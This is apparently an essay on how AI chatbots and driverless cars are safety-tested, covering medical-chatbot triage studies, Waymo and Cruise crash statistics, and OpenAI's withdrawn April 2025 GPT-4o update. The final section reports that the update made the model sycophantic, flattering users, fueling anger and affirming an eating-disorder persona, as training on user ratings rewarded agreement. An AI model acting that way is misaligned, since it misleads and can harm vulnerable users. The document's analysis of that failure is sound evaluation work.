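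The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants varied far more. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Others relied on how confident the chatbot sounded, and one seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to test it. A language model with the whole scenario in its prompt is unlikely to do any of this unless someone programs it to, and that person would first need to know how real patients behave.

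### Whether newer models do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. GPT-4o is two generations behind GPT-6 Astra. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people would get better results from them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so the finding is unconfirmed for current chatbots.

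The closest newer evidence comes from Google, which has a commercial interest in the result. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user about their symptoms before offering a list of possible diagnoses. On average, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate. This supports family doctor Kenny Lin's argument in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions.

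However, an interview addresses only the information that patients leave out. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses. They didn't score what users concluded from the list or did next, and in the Oxford study more was lost at that later stage. Their measure of accuracy also relied on the 1,228 users (about 9%) who reported a diagnosis from a professional. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether any version worked better than a web search.

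*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, has the same gap. In it, 802 US adults with a real appointment to prepare for used either a plain chatbot or one instructed to guide them through the preparation, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of those who used the guided version, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Doctors who reviewed the conversations also preferred the guided version overall, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' own. A developer therefore can't rely on users' satisfaction as evidence that the advice was good.

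Tests without human users give some idea of what 2026 models know. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on written questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The models made these errors on questions that someone else had already written clearly. If patients still omit symptoms and misread replies as they did in 2024, errors will be more frequent in use.

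### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance and can draw on a user's medical records. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the feature had rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

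The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians assigned every case a level of urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That made 16 conditions for each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers.

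ChatGPT Health was already public, though fewer people were using it than the publicity suggested. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) put its users at about 40 million a day, but Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies*, which relays a report in The Guardian, gives that figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health and describes the January launch as limited. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* also reports OpenAI as saying that availability was still limited. Even so, patients could act on the product's advice before any independent evaluation had appeared.

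The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, those with D as the single correct answer. They covered two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers. The chatbot's rating was too low in 33 of these, 28 of which were about asthma. Since the 16 versions of a case share the same illness, the sample is closer to two observations than to 64.

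In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Across both sets, it made 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses a real emergency, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses.

Reports that repeated the number often left out those details. Medical Brief wrote that the chatbot had underrated more than half of its cases, but that figure applies only to the emergencies, not to all 60 cases. In the commentary *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a patient safety specialist, interpreted the study as showing that the chatbot "systematically under-triaged" emergencies.

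OpenAI objected to the study's design rather than its sample. A spokesperson for the company told Healthcare Brew (2026) that conversations in ChatGPT don't typically go the way they did in the study, which made it "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In every prompt, the researchers required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and told it not to ask clarifying questions. They did not check whether a different prompt would change the results.

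Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter leaves out the hedged advice it might give in a normal conversation. Citing the Oxford study, they argued that real users would probably fare worse anyway, because patients describe their symptoms less completely than a doctor does. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about follow-up questions, since a patient who forgets to mention something can supply it if the chatbot asks.

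### Changing the answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the Mount Sinai cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or was reworded to sound like a patient, and whether the model chose a lettered option or answered in prose. Two language models then converted the main recommendation in each prose answer into a letter.

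| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's | Prose | 79% | 50% |

The formats barely differ on the full set of cases, but on the four emergencies the worst format's error rate is three times that of the best. The format most like a normal chat produced the worst score, which counts against OpenAI's argument.

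The answers themselves look less alarming than that score. In every emergency they marked as too low, the judges had given the answer a C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the judges recorded this advice as a C. When the same patient's message required the models to answer with a letter, they all chose D every time.

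An earlier experiment by the same team had suggested the opposite. Given an asthma case the team had written, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 10 of 75 answers when they had to reply with a letter, and in all 75 when they could write freely. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors in general, but withdrew that claim after the larger replication. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of format also varied among three small open-weight models. Writing freely helped one of them and seemed to hurt the other two. A simple classifier could identify the emergencies from the models' internal activity equally well under both formats, which suggests that the format mainly affects how a model selects its answer, not how it processes the case.

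The replication supported part of the Mount Sinai result, but not the 52% as a general rate for emergencies. The six models never missed ketoacidosis when they had to answer with a letter, whereas ChatGPT Health had missed it in 5 of 32 answers. But they did badly in every format on asthma with no measurements, which ChatGPT Health had rated too low in 15 of 16 answers. Whether rating it too low is a dangerous error depends on the answer key. The three physicians who wrote the key thought D was the only defensible answer for that patient, but the physician who audited the replication did not.

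No one has yet tested OpenAI's main claim, that the chatbot does better when it can ask questions. About 60% of the prose answers in the replication depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a multi-turn test the most important experiment missing from this literature.

The replication doesn't affect Mount Sinai's findings on suicide, which may be more serious. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line, but did so in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. Both versions required a letter, so that requirement can't explain the difference.

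A test that sound systems fail can also do harm. Patients may give up a tool that would have helped them, and a developer may train its chatbot to pick better multiple-choice letters when the problem lies elsewhere. In terms of the earlier worked example, if good systems often fail too, a fail has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 and gives a decision-maker less reason to hold a product back.

### What a test of a public chatbot needs

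Tests should use members of the public, typing in their own words to a chatbot that can ask them questions. They should measure what people decide or do afterwards, which doctors can't learn from reviewing a transcript. Xi (2026), in a summary for the site 2 Minute Medicine, describes a symptom-checker study that tracked both the care patients intended to seek and the care they actually sought.

Realistic test questions are hard to arrange. Half of the Mount Sinai cases included findings such as vital signs or laboratory values, which most people at home don't have. But a study that used only the questions users brought would contain few emergencies. If one user in 100 had an emergency, a study the size of Oxford's would include about 13. Written emergency cases are therefore still useful, provided that testers script the patient's replies in advance so that the chatbot can ask questions,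 as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose. Testers should also vary the format. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, included a control that removed the triage definitions from the chatbots' instructions and let them answer freely.

Evaluations most often lack a comparison with what people would do without the chatbot, and the Mount Sinai study has none. Suppose 70% of people with that kind of asthma attack would wait a day or two if they had no chatbot. A chatbot that wrongly told 52% of them to wait would then be an improvement, assuming they followed its advice. If only 20% would have waited, the same chatbot would make things worse. The baseline can't be assumed to be good, since people in the Oxford control group, who had no chatbot, also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were.

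The first trials with patients who are actually ill need supervision to keep them safe. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. That study also had no comparison group, and it took place at a single hospital.

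Imagined scenarios avoid the danger and are cheap enough to run before a launch. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298.

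## Driverless cars: how much driving shows that they are safe

Developers can test driverless cars in real traffic and count the crashes, so these tests can be much less artificial than the chatbot tests. But there is only about one death per 100 million miles of driving in the US, so a small fleet could be several times as dangerous as human drivers and still go years without killing anyone.

Robotaxis have done more driving without a human at the wheel than any other kind of car. They carry passengers within areas and conditions that the operator has chosen. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US service. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was its main competitor until October 2023.

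### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

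Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would get through the test without a failure at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on the base rate. The same formula applies to a chatbot that gives no harmful answers to *n* test prompts.

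Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to cars for the research organisation RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their inputs. Human drivers in the US were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse takes

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

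without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because a good car could easily fail the test. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Testers can make the test fairer by allowing some deaths, but then the car has to drive further:

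| Deaths allowed | Miles needed to match human drivers | Chance that a car twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 77% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that extending a test after a failure gives an unsafe car more chances to pass. The paper derives the same zero-failure formula from an engineering standard for road vehicles.

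The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Its fleet had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles on a single version would take about 16 months. Waymo instead pools the miles from every version, which it points out is common in vehicle safety research, and evaluates each new release separately before using it. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about future versions, particularly since an error in an update can reach every car at once.

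### Cruise and the crash of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the end. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. Cruise also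 left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later. It then recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

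Nobody died in the Cruise crash, so a safety test that counted deaths would have given the same result before and after it. Cruise's driving record was also too short to be strong evidence of safety. The company had advertised about 5 million driverless miles, and by the rule of three, that distance without a death rules out only rates above 60 deaths per 100 million miles, or 55 times the human rate.

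Less severe crashes could have provided more evidence about safety, but only with reliable mileage to calculate crash rates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The other companies' crash rates are therefore unknown.

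### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates over 271.3 million miles with human crash rates in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that involves contact with one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

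| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row may change, because Waymo leaves a crash out of it until it has obtained the police report.

Waymo's researchers have published the method and earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

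Other researchers can check much of this, since Waymo offers its mileage and crash lists for download and NHTSA publishes the underlying crash reports. Teoh and colleagues did so with a different method for about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people leave many real crashes unreported, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The judgments were subjective, companies had redacted parts of nearly all the reports, and the mileage still came from Waymo.

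The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall, but they use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues count only reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo finds that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' figures work out to 76% fewer. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction across all five areas would fall from 82% to about 74%. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the size of the advantage, but no plausible benchmark eliminates it.

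Both benchmarks describe the average human driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance data offer a partial check. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

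Easier roads could also explain some of the gap. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because they didn't know how many miles were driven on roads with each speed limit. But they excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, and Waymo's crashes were more likely than human drivers' to happen in the dark, which suggests that its driving wasn't easier in every respect.

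Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people who could be injured in a crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but it hasn't passed RAND's test, because the test allows no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo may not have been at fault in either crash. A fair comparison still has to include such deaths,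 because the human benchmark also includes deaths in crashes where the driver wasn't at fault.

RAND's human death rate is also a national average for all roads. On the surface streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so it isn't directly comparable with RAND's count of deaths. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

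Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate predicts about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish its number separately, but its three crashes with serious injury or death set a provisional maximum. The table gives the highest rate that remains consistent with each possible count at 95% confidence:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
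| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With one fatal crash, Waymo could claim a lower rate than the human 2.2, but not with two or three, even though its observed rate would still be half the human rate or less. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. The mileage is therefore strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on city streets, but it only suggests that they are involved in fewer deaths.

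The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths more likely, provided that the same kinds of crashes cause both. That condition is less certain to hold for a car that makes different mistakes from a person. Near misses are more common than injuries and would give an earlier signal, but they are less closely linked to deaths, so testers have to show that fewer near misses lead to fewer deaths.

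Simulation has a similar limit. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these were crashes that human drivers had, so a replay would be unlikely to include a car that pulls over with a pedestrian underneath it, unless someone had already thought of that failure.

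### Recalls and federal investigations

Several of Waymo's known faults barely affect its crash statistics. Its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out, and Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. But a child crossing in front of a school bus relies on traffic stopping, and if cars that fail to stop rarely hit anyone, the danger will be slow to show up in the injury count.

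Road closures have repeatedly caused trouble for Waymo's robotaxis. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV acted because three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

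Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the ban. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles are affected, the entire fleet. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane fault and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from it.

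The 82% and 95% reductions don't reflect these freeway faults, because Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison for lack of miles. Separately, the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### The cost of waiting for more proof

Human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes while regulators wait for better evidence. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written the 2016 study, and David Groves estimated how many lives might be lost by waiting. Their model compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It covered 500 scenarios for how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

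Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly every scenario over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives in the long term. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

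Waymo's record gives this argument some support. If regulators had kept its cars off the road until it could show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, the company would still be waiting. Waymo estimates that people driving the same miles would have had 55 more crashes with serious injury or death.

But the model's release rule requires knowing that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, and RAND's earlier work shows how hard that is to establish. In 22 billion miles, human drivers at the 2016 rate would be involved in about 240 deaths, and a car 10% safer in about 216. Random variation in the second figure is around 15 either way, so the car would have only about an even chance of demonstrating its advantage. Driving that far at Waymo's recent pace would take more than a century. A car 90% safer, by contrast, would have a 74% chance of getting through 275 million miles without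 a death. Requiring proof from deaths therefore means, in practice, requiring a large safety margin, the policy that Kalra and Groves argue against.

A regulator who stops requiring proof of safety can't tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. If robotaxis drove a tenth of all miles in a year with about 35,000 road deaths, as in 2015, the safer car would prevent about 350 deaths and the more dangerous one would add about 350. Injury data can help tell them apart because injuries are far more common than deaths, but only for companies that publish their mileage.

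The model's largest estimates of lives saved also depend on how much the cars improve after release. If cars 10% safer than people had replaced every human driver in 2015 and never improved, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 105,000 over 30 years. To save hundreds of thousands, the cars have to get much better, and the model assumes that releasing them earlier makes this happen sooner.

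The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in the first year, so the fall could be due to chance. The school bus recall suggests that finding a fault on the road doesn't guarantee that the fix will work. Early release can also set the technology back if it goes badly. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of Cruise's driverless program to a single crash, and the end of Uber's to a 2018 crash in which a test car killed a pedestrian.

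Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes a different objection, that being safer than human drivers is still "an unlivable standard" because people drive so badly. That is a good reason to keep demanding improvement after release, but a weaker reason to delay a car that is already safer, since the people it would replace will keep driving during the delay.

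Regulators can gather evidence of safety with less delay by letting a company expand its fleet as its safety record grows. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, so its early mistakes could affect far fewer people than the same mistakes would today. Regulators can also set limits by type of road. California's ban took Waymo off freeways, where it has little mileage and known faults, but let it keep driving on city streets.

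## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: released after passing its tests

A chatbot company can change its product for every user in a day, whereas Waymo has added cars to its fleet over years. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that month and, in much more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. Both are the company's own account, but the second is unusually frank about how the model passed its tests.

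### What changed in training

OpenAI shapes a model's behavior partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

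A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. A change that adds 10 percentage points to the ratings' share leaves the honest reply ahead, 0.76 to 0.74. Two such changes together raise the share to 30%, and the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.76 to 0.74. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the honest reply score higher both times.

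According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), people tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm what they said, and so do the models that developers train to predict people's preferences. Training on either set of ratings therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

### What the tests covered

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
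|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on stored prompts | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Conversations with in-house experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some experts said it "felt" slightly off |
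| A/B test, comparing versions on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

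The experts didn't identify the problem either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the experts' vague unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

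### Three faults in the release process

The lack of a sycophancy test was the simplest fault and would have been easy to fix. If, for example, the old version endorsed a user's bad idea in 15% of test conversations and the new one in 25%, about 250 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Writing good test conversations takes care. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, which excludes mistakes the model would make anyway, so a tester has to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Even that would miss some of what went wrong in April, because a model can encourage someone's anger without endorsing any false statement.

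A separate fault was treating users' approval as a proxy for benefit to them. In most of the cases so far, the proxy was only weakly related to the outcome that mattered. Here, higher approval could mean a worse model for users, because flattery earns approval. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely. A longer one might have helped, since OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

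The decision rule was also at fault, because it gave quantitative results more weight than testers' concerns. Whether that was a mistake given what was known at the time depends on how much each result should have changed the estimated chance of sycophancy. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that users like 90% of those and 70% of the others. A good A/B test result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 12.5%. Now suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, regardless of whether users like them. Their unease raises the chance from 12.5% to 30%. That may not justify canceling a launch, but it easily justifies a few days of targeted testing.

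If the testers also felt uneasy about half of all good updates, the chance of a bad update would rise only to about 15%. Neither of OpenAI's accounts says how often testers felt uneasy about good updates, so an outsider can't tell how strong a warning their unease was. A company could measure this rate by recording its testers' verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

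Fixing only one of these faults might not have been enough. If OpenAI had added a sycophancy test but kept the same decision rule, it could have seen a worrying score and launched anyway because users were happy. At the time, it used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block a launch directly. If OpenAI had given testers' warnings more weight but hadn't followed them up with a measurement, it would still have had to guess what "slightly off" meant.

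### What users saw and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to someone who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

It is much less clear how much harm followed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of people or how they affect users' beliefs and mental health.

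Lawsuits against OpenAI make broader claims, most of which aren't specifically about the April update. One of the earliest concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades*, from Edelson, the law firm representing his parents, describes months of earlier conversations with ChatGPT. The update came out 13 days after he died, so it can't have contributed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's position that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

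In February 2026, the Superior Court of California brought 12 cases, including the Raines', into one proceeding (*Order Re*, 2026). The petition to coordinate them alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing" and that its "heightened sycophancy" fostered psychological dependency. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o as a product. By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases involves a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update.

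A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", and National Law Review notes that this distinction could be decisive because product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, the court treated the chatbot as a product. Separately, Courthouse News reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide in favor of a related state case.

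Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to keep users hooked. These remain allegations. OpenAI's own accounts show that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but they don't show that such a test would have prevented any of the deaths.

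### Whether monitoring can replace testing

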